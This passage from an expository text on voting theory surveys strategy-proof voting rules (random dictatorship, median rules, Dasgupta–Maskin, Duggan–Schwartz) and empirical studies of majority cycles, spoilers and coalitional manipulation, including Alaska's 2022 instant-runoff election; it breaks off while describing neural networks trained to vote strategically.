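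According to Laraki, critics of majority judgment, including Felsenthal and Machover (2008) in *The Majority Judgement voting procedure*, have concentrated on two other faults. The method may reject a Condorcet winner, and it allows the no-show paradox, in which a voter would do better to stay home than to vote honestly. For example, suppose three voters score A at 2, 5 and 6 and B at 1, 4 and 9, so A wins with a median of 5 to B's 4. Two more voters then each score A at 10 and B at 9. B now wins by 9 to 6, although both new voters prefer A. They could have kept A ahead by scoring B at 0, so the paradox is also a reason to exaggerate.

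Laraki replies that every Condorcet method has the no-show paradox too, and that the paradox is less likely under majority judgment than a tie is under plurality. *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting* (Balinski and Laraki, 2020) adds that the paradox can't happen under majority judgment with only three grades. Score voting never has the paradox, because a voter who scores A above B always adds more to A's total than to B's.

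Jean-François Laslier raises a more basic objection in *The strange "Majority Judgment"* (2018). He argues that choosing the best median amounts to satisfying one half of the population and neglecting the other, which conflicts with the idea that everyone takes part in a democracy. The property he objects to also limits exaggeration. In the example with five scores, the median stays at 6 if the two lowest voters change their 4 and 5 to 0, whether they do so to gain an advantage or because they have come to detest the candidate.

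## Where strategy-proof voting is possible

Gibbard's theorem assumes that at least three outcomes are possible, that chance plays no part, that voters may rank the outcomes in any order, and that the procedure ends in exactly one of them. It also requires that every voter have a dominant strategy. If we relax any of these conditions, some methods without a dictator can be strategy-proof or nearly so. Most of these methods have serious drawbacks, and ratings rarely improve on rankings.

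### Two possible outcomes

With two candidates, majority vote is strategy-proof, while score voting gives voters a reason to exaggerate. Any strategy-proof method for two candidates has to ignore how strongly people feel, because a voter who could gain influence by reporting a stronger preference would always do so. Splitting a choice among three candidates into a series of two-way votes doesn't make it strategy-proof, since the series as a whole still has three possible outcomes.

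### Letting chance decide

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that turn voters' rankings, without ties, into a probability of winning for each candidate. He called such a rule strategy-proof if no voter can ever raise her expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever utilities lie behind her true one. He gave three examples, all of which he considered unattractive:

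- Draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice.
- Draw two candidates at random and use the ballots to hold a majority vote between them.
- Toss a coin to decide which of these two rules to use.

Under the random-ballot rule, a voter's ballot matters only if it is the one drawn, and then she wants her favorite at the top. Under the random-pair rule, a false ranking can only help the candidate she likes less in the pair. For the earlier election with 21 voters, the two rules give these chances of winning:

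| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 8/21 | 7/21 | 6/21 | 0 |
| Random pair | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

A is the most likely winner under the random-ballot rule, although 13 of the 21 voters rank A last. Under the random-pair rule, D wins one time in six, although every voter prefers B to D.

Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple rules. A unilateral rule depends on only one particular voter's ballot. It need not elect that voter's favorite; it might choose between her top two by coin toss. A duple rule allows only two particular candidates to win, whatever the ballots are.

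The proof relies on the fact that, in a strategy-proof rule, swapping two neighboring candidates on a ballot can only shift probability between those two. Suppose a voter could raise the total chance of her top two candidates by swapping them. She would gain by doing so if she liked both about equally and disliked all the others about equally. The same reasoning applies to her top three, her top four and so on. Plurality lacks this property even when ties are settled by lot, because a voter who swaps C, her first choice, with B, her second, may take the victory away from A.

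If a rule must also never elect a candidate when everyone prefers some other candidate, a duple rule can't be part of the mixture, because everyone may prefer a third candidate to both of the two it allows. With three or more candidates, only random dictatorship remains, in which each voter has a fixed chance of being the one whose favorite wins. The random-ballot rule is the version that gives all voters the same chance.

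Random dictatorship treats voters equally and rewards honesty, but a candidate with 1 percent of the first preferences has a 1 percent chance of winning. It also ignores compromise candidates. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives an example with 1,000 voters and 1,001 candidates. Each voter has a different favorite, and all of them rank the remaining candidate second. Random dictatorship never elects that candidate.

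Random dictatorship can make everyone worse off because it ignores compromise candidates. Suppose one of two voters values A, B and C at 10, 8 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 8 and 10. Random dictatorship elects A or C with equal probability, so each voter can expect 5 on average, but both would get 8 if B were certain to win. Gibbard showed that if we also require that no other lottery would be better for everyone, only an ordinary dictatorship is left.

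Ties in the voters' rankings complicate these results. For example, a rule might elect the dictator's favorite but, if the dictator has several favorites, let a second voter, whom Gibbard called the "prime henchman", choose among them. This rule is strategy-proof but isn't a mixture of unilateral and duple rules. Gibbard thought his theorem still mattered, because any strategy-proof rule that accepts ties must behave like one of his mixtures whenever nobody reports a tie.

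### Lotteries that use ratings

Gibbard's 1977 theorem covers only ranked ballots. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard 1978) extends it to ballots of any kind, as long as each voter has finitely many to choose from. If every voter has a dominant strategy whatever her utilities are, the procedure is again a mixture of unilateral and duple procedures, at least when voters use their dominant strategies.

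But a unilateral procedure can use strength of preference. Suppose there are three candidates, and the counters draw one voter at random and offer her two options:

- She names one candidate, who wins with probability 2/3, while each of the others wins with probability 1/6.
- She names two candidates, each of whom wins with probability 1/2.

A voter who values the candidates at 10, 8 and 0 expects 8 from naming one candidate and 9 from naming two, so she names two. If her values are 10, 1 and 0, she expects about 6.8 from naming one and 5.5 from naming two, so she names one. In general, she names two if her middle candidate is worth more to her than the average of her best and worst. A ranking doesn't include this information, and she has no reason to misreport it.

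The drawback is that A loses at least one time in three even if A is every voter's favorite. In an unpublished 1980 paper, Aanund Hylland proved that with three or more candidates, the only strategy-proof rules that always elect a unanimous favorite are random dictatorships, even if voters report utilities instead of rankings. So no strategy-proof rule can avoid this drawback and keep the benefit. Dutta and colleagues gave a simpler proof of Hylland's theorem, assuming that each voter has a single favorite and that her utilities for the other candidates can take any lower values.

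Rules other than random dictatorship can be strategy-proof and satisfy unanimity if every voter who prefers one candidate to another does so by at least some minimum amount. This condition concerns how strongly voters actually feel, so using a ballot with whole-number scores doesn't guarantee it. As the minimum shrinks toward zero, any convergent sequence of such rules approaches random dictatorship.

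### How close an honest lottery can come to score voting

Hylland's theorem leaves open how well a strategy-proof lottery could do if we gave up unanimity and judged it by the voters' total satisfaction. In *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013) compared such lotteries with honest score voting. They rescaled each voter's utilities so that her favorite candidate counts as 1 and her least favorite as 0, then asked what share of the highest possible total each rule achieves on average under the worst-case preferences.

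With two candidates, majority vote guarantees the whole total on this scale. For three candidates and many voters, they found:

| Rule | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|
| Elect a candidate at random | 1/3 |
| Random ballot | about 1/2 |
| Random pair | about 1/2 |
| Best rule using only the ranking on one random ballot | between 0.610 and 0.611 |
| Best rule using only rankings | between 0.616 and 0.641 |
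| Best rule using the ratings on one random ballot | above 0.660 |

Ratings help here because a rule that uses the scores on a single ballot can guarantee more than any rule that uses everyone's rankings. The improvement is small, and it requires rules that sometimes fail to elect a unanimous favorite.

The guarantees are low because they cover the worst cases. In the score election with three voters, where A has 24 points and B has 26, a random ballot elects A two times in three, so the expected total is about 24.7, or 95 percent of B's. The worst cases resemble the example with two voters who both like B. If each values B at 9.9 instead of 8, electing B gives them a total of 19.8, but a random ballot gives them only 10.

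No strategy-proof rule for three or more candidates and voters, however it uses the ratings, can guarantee 94 percent. To prove this, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen consider an election with three voters, shown here on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 23 | 20 | 10 |

To reach 94 percent of 23, a rule must elect A with a probability of at least 0.54, so voter 1's expected score is at most 8.38. If she lowers her score for A to almost 0, A's total falls to about 16 and B becomes the best choice. The rule must now reach 94 percent of B's 20 points, so if p, q and r are the new chances of A, B and C, then 16p + 20q + 10r must be at least 18.8. Voter 1's true expected score, 7p + 10q, can't exceed 8.38, because otherwise she would gain by lying. Subtracting gives 9p + 10q + 10r ≥ 10.42, which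 is impossible because the three chances add up to 1 and the left side therefore can't exceed 10.

With many candidates, the guarantees get much worse. Lee (2019), in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, analyzed a rule that picks a random voter, then tosses a coin to decide whether to elect her favorite or a random candidate from roughly her top m^(1/3), where m is the number of candidates. Its guaranteed share shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/3), so eight times as many candidates cut the share to about a quarter. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen had already proved that the guaranteed share cannot shrink more slowly under any strategy-proof rule that uses only rankings or only the ratings on a single random ballot.

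### Candidates on a line

Gibbard's theorem also fails if voters' preferences are single-peaked. Suppose three members of a committee want to spend 2, 5 and 9 million dollars on a park, and the committee chooses the median, 5. The member who wants 2 can change the result only by naming a figure above 5, which would raise the spending. The member who wants 9 can only lower it. If the committee used the average instead, the result would be about 5.3, and the member who wants 5 could get exactly 5 by asking for 4.

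Moulin, who introduced phantom voters, showed in 1980 which other rules have this property. As *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains, his rules add phantom voters with fixed favorites and take the median of all the favorites, real and phantom. With n voters and n − 1 phantoms, these are the only rules for single-peaked preferences that are strategy-proof, treat voters alike and never choose an option when everyone prefers another. For the committee, phantoms at 0 and 10 leave the median at 5. Two phantoms at 0 produce 2, the lowest real request, and two at 4 produce 4. Groups of voters can't manipulate these rules either.

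All of these rules use only each voter's favorite, which is less information than a ranking and much less than a set of scores. Asking for less information can be an advantage. In the earlier election with 100 voters, where A is on the left, B in the center and C on the right, A's supporters could win under minimax by ranking the candidates A, C, B, although no voter on this line honestly holds that ranking. If voters only name their favorites and the median wins, B is elected, and A's supporters cannot improve the result by naming C because that could only help C, whom they like least.

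Strategy-proof voting doesn't require single-peaked preferences. It is enough that every possible profile has a Condorcet winner and the rule elects that candidate. A voter who prefers y to the winner x already counts toward y in the vote between them, so she can't get y elected by lying. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, showed that the set of profiles with a Condorcet winner can hardly be enlarged without losing this result, even if the rule may use lotteries. Suppose the number of voters is odd and we add profiles to that set. If small changes to the ballots connect all the profiles in the larger set closely enough, random dictatorships are the only strategy-proof rules under which each candidate is certain to win at some profile.

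### Voters who see only good and bad candidates

Approval voting is strategy-proof if every voter divides the candidates into good and bad and is indifferent within each group. This follows from Brams and Fishburn's result about voters with two levels of preference. Such a voter's one admissible ballot gives each good candidate the largest possible advantage over each bad one, and she doesn't care which good candidate wins.

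The approval winner is also a sensible choice, because no other candidate can beat it head-to-head. If x has more approvals than y, then more voters approve of x but not y than approve of y but not x, so more voters prefer x to y than y to x.

When a voter sees each candidate as either good or bad, with no preferences within each group, approval ballots work better than plurality ballots, which force her to choose one candidate even if she thinks two are good. But ratings have no advantage over a ranking that allows ties, because she could rank all the good candidates equal first and all the bad ones equal last.

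### Why restricting preferences doesn't rescue ratings

Dasgupta and Maskin proved that if a method is strategy-proof and decisive, voters' rankings alone must determine the winner. Unlike Gibbard's theorem, this holds for two candidates and for any restricted set of preferences, including single-peaked ones. The theorem has these assumptions:

- The electorate is a continuum, a mathematical stand-in for a very large number of voters.
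- No voter is indifferent between two candidates.
- Voters have finitely many different ballots available.
- The method names one winner without using chance, except in a negligible share of profiles.
- No group of voters can misreport their preferences in a way that benefits all of them.

The proof starts from two profiles with the same rankings but different strengths of preference, and supposes that they have different winners. We change the first profile into the second by changing the utilities of all voters with one ranking, then those with the next, and so on. At some step the winner changes, say from x to y. The voters whose utilities changed at that step all have the same ranking. If they prefer y, they would gain by reporting the new utilities when their true ones are the old ones. If they prefer x, they would gain by reporting the old utilities when their true ones are the new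 ones. Either way, the method isn't strategy-proof. According to the paper, the result still holds if only very small groups can coordinate.

The theorem's assumptions about chance and indifference matter. The lottery that offers a random voter two options uses strength of preference, but it isn't decisive. The theorem doesn't cover voters who see candidates only as good or bad, because they are indifferent between many of them.

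Dasgupta and Maskin then added strategy-proofness to the conditions of their earlier theorem about majority rule, which include equal treatment and a winner who doesn't change when a loser drops out. Only majority rule can satisfy all these conditions, and it still does so exactly when the possible rankings can't form a cycle. To see why other methods fail with two candidates, suppose 60 percent of voters prefer x to y, but y wins. If the method treats voters and candidates equally, x must win when the percentages are reversed. But then a third of y's supporters could pretend to prefer x, which would restore the original percentages and elect y.

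If voters can also submit rankings that nobody honestly holds, they may create a false cycle. For this case, Dasgupta and Maskin propose a lottery among the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside it. In the election with 100 voters, all three candidates are in this set if A's supporters falsely rank C above B. A supporter who values A, B and C at 10, 8 and 0 would then give up a certain 8 from B's victory for an average of 6. One who values them at 10, 1 and 0 would gain from the false ranking, unless she is very averse to risk. The protection therefore depends on voters fearing the chance of a worse result.

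Without the condition about losers dropping out, the Borda count can also meet the remaining conditions for some sets of possible rankings. Suppose the only possible rankings are those of the majority cycle, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The honest ballot of a voter who ranks the candidates A-B-C gives A one point more than B, and neither of the other two ballots gives A a larger lead. The same is true for her other preferences, so she gains nothing by voting dishonestly. Dasgupta and Maskin show that when there are three candidates and each is ranked in the middle by some possible voter, only majority rule and the Borda count, which both use rankings, can meet the remaining conditions.

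### Honesty as the best reply on average

A voting method is Bayesian incentive compatible if honesty is each voter's best choice on average, given what she expects from others and assuming they are honest. This is a weaker standard than requiring honesty to be a dominant strategy. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) studied it in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*. In their model, each voter privately learns how much each alternative is worth to her, between 0 and 1. Voters' values may be correlated, but every combination must be possible, and their joint distribution must have a density. A method is efficient if no other method would give some voter a higher average payoff, calculated before she learns her values, without giving another voter a lower one.

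Under these assumptions, only a dictatorship is both efficient and incentive compatible. An efficient method must choose the alternative with the highest weighted sum of the voters' values. Unless one voter has all the weight, some voter has a positive weight of at most one half, and she gains on average by reporting 1 for her best alternative and 0 for her worst.

This result holds even for two alternatives. Majority vote is strategy-proof, but it isn't efficient by this standard because it doesn't take into account how much is at stake for each voter. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen could call it optimal only because they gave every voter the same stake.

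Ratings can still be useful if we accept less than full efficiency. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite Kim (2017), who found that a method that responds to voters' preferences between lotteries can produce more total satisfaction than any method based on rankings, while honesty remains the best reply on average. With two alternatives and independent preferences, however, the best such methods are weighted majority votes. They also cite Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), who showed that a group can come close to efficiency by linking many independent copies of the same decision, but this isn't possible with a single presidential election.

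### Rules that allow several winners

Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, extended the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to rules that allow ties, without assuming that voters agree about how ties will be broken. Voters' expectations can differ, as they did when the US House of Representatives had to settle the 1824 presidential election.

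*Two statements of the Duggan-Schwartz theorem* (Ianovski, 2016) gives an equivalent version of the theorem in terms of optimists and pessimists. An optimist judges a set of winners by the member she likes best, and a pessimist by the member she likes least. Suppose there are at least three candidates and each can win alone. If neither an optimist nor a pessimist can ever gain by misreporting her ranking, some voter is a weak dictator, whose first choice is always among the winners.

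A weak dictator can be harmless. Suppose a rule elects every candidate whom at least one voter ranks first. Every voter is then a weak dictator, and nobody can manipulate the rule. But in the election with 21 voters, the rule leaves A, B and C tied, and someone still has to choose among them.

Duggan and Schwartz's theorem holds even if voters also rank options that can't win, which might help vote counters infer how strongly voters feel about the options that can. The theorem covers only rankings, but approval voting has the same problem with ties: a voter still has to know how the others voted. In the earlier approval election, one voter prefers A to B and B to C. If the others give A, B and C totals of 1, 2 and 2, an optimist should approve only of A, which produces a three-way tie. If the totals are 0, 1 and 2, approving only of A elects C, so she should also approve of B to make it tie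 with C.

The theorem doesn't apply to committees of a fixed size, because no candidate can win alone. Ianovski and Wilson (2016), in *Manipulability of consular election rules*, studied elections for two seats, like those for the consuls of ancient Rome. They proved that a strategy-proof rule must have a dictator unless it amounts to two separate single-winner rules that never elect the same candidate. They suspect that something similar is true of larger committees.

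## How often spoilers and rewarded strategy occur

A single profile, however rare, is enough to show that a method violates Arrow's conditions or gives some voter a reason to vote dishonestly. Researchers have estimated how often such cases occur by recounting the ballots of real elections, building artificial elections from opinion surveys and simulating voters with random preferences. Their estimates differ widely, mostly because they make different assumptions about voters' preferences and how many voters act together.

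### Majority cycles

Any method that settles two-way races by majority has spoilers when the majorities form a cycle. In the simplest model of how often cycles occur, impartial culture, each voter picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. With three voters and three candidates, 12 of the 216 possible profiles (5.6 percent) contain a cycle. For a very large electorate the figure is about 8.8 percent, and it rises with the number of candidates. William Gehrlein and other theorists have calculated such probabilities for many models.

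Real voters don't pick rankings at random, and even a small departure from randomness makes cycles very unlikely in a large electorate. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, credits this point to Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent, whose 1967 model gave one ranking some extra weight. Suppose 500 of 10,000 voters rank the candidates A, B, C and the rest choose rankings at random. On average, A then leads both B and C by 500 votes, and B leads C by 500, while chance typically shifts each margin by about 100. A cycle can form only if chance reverses at least one of these leads, which would take a shift about five times the usual size.

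For a long time there was little evidence from actual elections. *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (Van Deemen 2014) reviewed the studies up to then and called the question "still unsettled". By 2010, researchers had examined only 265 elections in 47 studies, partly because most elections use plurality ballots, which record only a first choice. They had found a few real cycles. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard 2001) reported one in a poll of Danish voters' preferences for prime minister.

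Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, have since studied 253 national elections in 59 countries. They used post-election surveys, which averaged about 1,700 respondents. Each respondent rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella converted these ratings into rankings. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle in place of a Condorcet winner. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but the cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for underrepresented voters. They also checked every set of three parties or candidates for cycles lower in the order, and found cycles in 5 of 8,099 sets.

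They drew 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents to check whether luck in sampling could hide cycles. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, no sample contained a cycle. Even very close races rarely produced one. In the Dutch survey of 2017, the conservative VVD led the GreenLeft party by 376 respondents to 368, and the center-left D66 led the VVD by 342 to 327. Reversing both leads would create a cycle, but only voters who rank GreenLeft first, the VVD second and D66 last help to reverse both. Only about 5 percent of respondents ranked them that way, because few people put the party in the middle last. Preferences in these surveys are close enough to single-peaked to prevent cycles, though not strictly so.

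This is strong evidence about national elections, but it may not apply to committees or party primaries, where the options often don't lie on a line from left to right. The surveys also can't show whether parties would have nominated different candidates under another voting method.

### Spoilers in real elections

Since cycles are rare, most spoilers must come from elections that a Condorcet winner loses. In the 41 presidential elections, the candidate with the most votes was the Condorcet winner about 79 percent of the time. In Mexico in 2000, Vicente Fox won the most votes, although the survey suggests that he would have lost to each of his rivals head-to-head. The Condorcet winner, Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas Solórzano, came third. Whenever a Condorcet winner loses, the result would have been different if some of the other losers had withdrawn, so spoilers seem to be fairly common when only first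 choices count.

For instant-runoff voting, researchers can use the ballots themselves. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, collected the ballots of 182 American elections for political office in which nobody had a majority of first preferences. They searched them by computer for several kinds of failure:

| What went wrong | Elections out of 182 |
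|---|---|
| The Condorcet winner lost | 2 |
| Removing one or more losers would have changed the winner | 3 |
| The winner would have lost if some voters had ranked her higher | 3 |
| A loser would have won if some voters had ranked her lower | 2 |
| Some voters would have done better by staying home | 1 |
| Some voters would have gained by ranking a compromise candidate first | 7 |
| The winner ended with less than half of all ballots cast | 95 |

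The last failure is common because many ballots rank neither finalist. It is weak evidence about spoilers, but it undercuts the claim that the method guarantees a majority winner. Some cities let voters rank only a few candidates. The winner fell short of half the ballots in 57 of the 72 elections where this limit prevented a complete ranking, and in 38 of the 110 others.

The three elections with spoilers, 1.6 percent of the sample, were Burlington's 2009 mayoral race, Minneapolis's 2021 council race in Ward 2 and Alaska's August 2022 special election. At least 100 other American elections had a majority winner in the first round, and including them lowers the rate to about 1 percent.

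The Minneapolis race is the only one of the 182 without a Condorcet winner. After the minor candidates were eliminated, Robin Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 4,056 votes to 4,037, Arab would have beaten Cam Gordon by 4,324 to 4,099, and Gordon would have beaten Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635. These results form a majority cycle, so no method that settles two-way races by majority could have avoided a spoiler.

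A rate of 1 or 2 percent is low, but many of the elections counted probably had only two strong candidates, and the rate is likely to be higher in close three-way races. In races with many candidates, Graham-Squire and McCune could not test every combination of withdrawals. The count also leaves out politicians who stayed out of a race to avoid being spoilers. *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) mentions earlier work by Green-Armytage in which instant-runoff voting more often gave candidates a reason to leave a race than did a version that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

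### Alaska in August 2022

Alaska's special election was the state's first under instant-runoff voting. Mary Peltola had 75,799 first preferences, and her Republican rivals, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich, had 58,974 and 53,810, so Begich dropped out. Of his voters, 27,070 had ranked Palin second, 15,478 had ranked Peltola second, and 11,262 had ranked nobody else. Peltola therefore won the final round. The ballots also give the results of the other two-way races:

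| Race | Votes |
|---|---|
| Peltola against Palin | 91,277 to 86,044 |
| Begich against Palin | 101,229 to 63,621 |
| Begich against Peltola | 87,888 to 79,458 |

For the last race, Graham-Squire and McCune give Begich's total as 93,052, apparently because they added Palin's first preferences instead of his own. The mistake doesn't affect their conclusion. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) likewise finds that Begich was the Condorcet winner, based on the state's records of individual ballots.

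The 34,078 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second got the candidate they liked least. If 5,400 of them had ranked Begich first, Palin would have been eliminated instead of Begich, and he would have won. He would also have won if the same 5,400 people had stayed home. Peltola could also have lost by gaining support. If 6,000 voters who ranked only Palin had ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated, and Begich would still have beaten Peltola.

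The same three candidates ran again in November, along with a fourth who got less than 2 percent of the vote. Palin's supporters had unusually good information about what had gone wrong in August, but few seem to have acted on it. Palin again finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich. This time Peltola was the Condorcet winner, probably because of higher turnout, and none of the August failures recurred.

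### Why manipulable profiles can't be negligibly rare

Gibbard's theorem would matter less if the profiles that reward a false ballot were so rare that nobody would ever meet one. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, proved that this is impossible for ranked methods under impartial culture. Take n voters, k candidates and a rule that picks one winner. Let ε be the smallest share of profiles at which we would have to change the winner to make the rule strategy-proof. If k is at least 3, the share of profiles at which some single voter can gain by submitting a false ranking is at least

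ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶).

This bound is far too small to serve as an estimate. For 100 voters, three candidates and an ε of 0.1, it is about 10⁻²⁶⁷. Mossel and Rácz wanted to know how fast the share can shrink as elections grow, so they did not try to make the bound tight. They showed that the share shrinks no faster than a fixed power of n and k, which rules out an exponential decline. For three candidates, Ehud Friedgut and colleagues had already proved a more informative bound, a constant times ε⁶/n, which halves when the electorate doubles.

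The theorem also bears on whether computing a successful false ballot is too hard for voters. Mossel and Rácz showed that picking a voter at random and shuffling four neighboring candidates on her ballot works in more than a negligible share of cases, although some problems of this kind are hard in the worst case.

Under impartial culture, every large election is nearly tied, so individual voters have more opportunities to gain from strategic voting than they do in practice. Even so, those opportunities become rarer as the electorate grows. Durand cites a 2023 result by Lirong Xia for many standard methods under impartial culture. According to this result, the chance that a group of limited size can gain is roughly proportional to its size divided by the square root of the number of voters, until the chance levels off. With a million voters, one person's chance is on the order of one in a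 thousand, while a group of a thousand has a substantial chance. Most studies of large elections therefore look at groups.

### How often a group could gain

Green-Armytage and colleagues compared 54 voting methods in simulated elections with three candidates. Their main data came from the Politbarometer, a German survey in which people rate politicians on a thermometer scale. They treated the ratings as utilities and formed an election from each set of three politicians. They counted an election as manipulable if, when everyone votes honestly, the voters who prefer some other candidate to the winner could elect that candidate by changing only their own ballots. They also recorded how often honest ballots elected the candidate with the highest total utility.

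| Method | A group could gain | Honest ballots elect the candidate with the highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 0% | 51.8% |
| Instant-runoff | 2.0% | 94.5% |
| Minimax | 15.4% | 95.2% |
| Plurality | 22.5% | 90.3% |
| Approval | 28.1% | 95.4% |
| Score, with rescaling | 29.7% | 95.5% |
| Borda | 37.7% | 95.4% |
| Score, without rescaling | 81.9% | 100% |

The two rows for score voting differ greatly because they define an honest ballot differently. Without rescaling, a voter who rates three politicians at 60, 55 and 40 out of 100 submits those numbers, and anyone who exaggerates has far more influence than she does. With rescaling, honest voters already use the whole scale, so exaggeration gains less, and the share of manipulable elections falls from 82 to 30 percent. Under either definition, score voting is much easier for a group to manipulate than instant-runoff voting.

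The measure assumes that a whole group can find the right ballots and agree to cast them, which makes every method look more vulnerable to strategy than it probably is. But it is also lenient, because it leaves out what happens if both sides vote strategically.

Green-Armytage and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other sources of preferences: American surveys from 1972 to 2008, two spatial models, impartial culture, and a model in which every division of the voters among the possible rankings is equally likely. In the spatial models, voters and candidates have positions on either one issue or eight, and voters prefer closer candidates. Instant-runoff voting and a hybrid that first looks for a Condorcet winner were the most resistant to manipulation in both sets of survey data, the eight-issue model and the model with equally likely divisions. Under impartial culture, groups could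 manipulate many methods almost every time. In the one-issue model, one of the Condorcet methods did better than instant-runoff.

*New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014) compares 22 voting systems and similarly finds that instant-runoff and its variants generally resist manipulation by groups of voters best, though apparently not when preferences are single-peaked. The earlier election with 100 voters suggests why. Instant-runoff eliminates the center candidate B, but six of C's supporters could elect B by ranking B first.

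### More candidates

Some methods look better with three candidates than with more. Durand, a researcher at Nokia Bell Labs, studied how the number of candidates affects ranked methods. He used the model that gives one ranking extra weight, in which a share θ of the voters hold that ranking and the rest choose at random. For each method he found a critical value of θ. In a large electorate, a group can almost always gain by voting strategically if θ is below this value and almost never if it is above.

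The critical value for plurality is easy to derive. Suppose there are m candidates and A is at the top of the favored ranking. A's share of the honest vote is θ + (1 − θ)/m. For any rival B, half of the random voters prefer B to A, a share of (1 − θ)/2, and they can all vote for B. They succeed if

(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m, or θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

With four candidates, A needs a 20 percent head start to be safe. A then has 40 percent of the vote, and so does B if everyone who prefers B to A votes for B. With eleven candidates, A needs a 29 percent head start. In a runoff between the top two, A needs about 6 percent with four candidates and 15 percent with eleven. Under instant-runoff voting, any head start is enough if the electorate is large.

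Durand tested the predictions on ballots that FairVote collected from 162 American instant-runoff elections and on Netflix users' ratings of movies, which he treated as 2,243 elections with 3 to 11 candidates. In the Netflix data, groups could manipulate instant-runoff voting in less than 12 percent of elections, whatever the number of candidates. The top-two runoff is identical to instant-runoff with three candidates, but with seven or eight it becomes easier to manipulate than minimax. With three candidates, plurality is as easy to manipulate as minimax, and Borda is easier to manipulate than either. Plurality becomes easier to manipulate as candidates are added.

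The methods came in much the same order in both data sets, although real elections were far less open to manipulation than contests between movies. Voters usually have a clearer favorite among politicians, so the candidate who wins when everyone votes honestly has a larger lead. Bucklin's and Coombs's methods, two less common ranked methods, fitted the predictions less well.

Durand left out rated methods, but earlier simulations with the same data included them. Groups could manipulate approval, score and STAR voting in more than 59 percent of the American elections and more than 93 percent of the Netflix ones. The Netflix users gave actual ratings, but the American voters had only ranked the candidates and the simulations used invented scores, so the American figures for these methods are weak evidence.

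### Why instant-runoff voting resists groups

In an earlier paper, *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025), Durand traced the method's resistance to a property of some winners. He calls candidate A a super Condorcet winner if A has more than an average share of first preferences whenever the ballots are reduced to A and any set of rivals. No group can then prevent A from winning.

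Here is a small example that he gives, with 11 voters:

| | 5 voters | 4 voters | 2 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | B | A | C |
| Second | A | C | A |
| Third | C | B | B |

A has 4 of the 11 first preferences, which is more than a third, and beats both rivals head-to-head. C drops out and A beats B by 6 to 5. B's five supporters want to eliminate A before the final round. C needs three of their votes to pass A, but that leaves B with only two, so B drops out.

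The argument is general. As long as B is in the race, all the honest votes for A come from people who prefer A to B, and B's supporters can't take those votes away. Those votes are more than an average share, so A can never be last. B therefore either drops out or loses to A in the final round. Plurality doesn't have this protection. In the same election, honest plurality ballots elect B, but the two voters who rank C first can elect A by voting for A.

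Some instant-runoff winners lack this property. In the election with 100 voters, A wins but would lose to B head-to-head, so the guarantee doesn't apply. It also didn't apply to Peltola, who would have lost to Begich head-to-head.

### What voters would need to know

Voters who could gain by voting strategically may never notice the opportunity. Pat McCarthy won the 2008 race for county executive in Pierce County, Washington. In Graham-Squire and McCune's account, Shawn Bunney led on first preferences with 118,690 votes, followed by McCarthy with 92,208 and the third candidate, Calvin Goings, with 77,417. Some of Bunney's supporters preferred Goings to McCarthy, and 15,000 of them could have elected Goings by ranking him first. But if more than about 26,500 had done so, Bunney would have been eliminated and McCarthy would still have won. Nobody could have planned this from an ordinary poll.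 Graham-Squire and McCune think Alaska's was the only one of the seven elections in which voters could have worked out that they should compromise.

In *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, Eggers and Nowacki used 160 election surveys with about 220,000 respondents to calculate how much each respondent could expect to gain by casting her best ballot instead of her honest one, given imperfect beliefs about the result. When voters predict the result fairly well and few others are strategic, the average gain is about five times as large under plurality as under instant-runoff. The gap widens if voters know less or if more of them are strategic.

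But the comparison can reverse if we count the voters who gain instead of adding up their gains. When beliefs are precise and everyone else votes honestly, a larger share of voters can benefit from a strategic ballot under instant-runoff than under plurality, though each gains less.

In a committee, one member's vote may decide the result. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) studied this case in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* by training more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's utilities and limited information about the other voters, such as how many ranked each candidate first or who won each two-way race, and then chose a ranking to submit. The researchers measured the network's average gain in utility as a share of the difference in utility between that voter's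 best and worst candidates.

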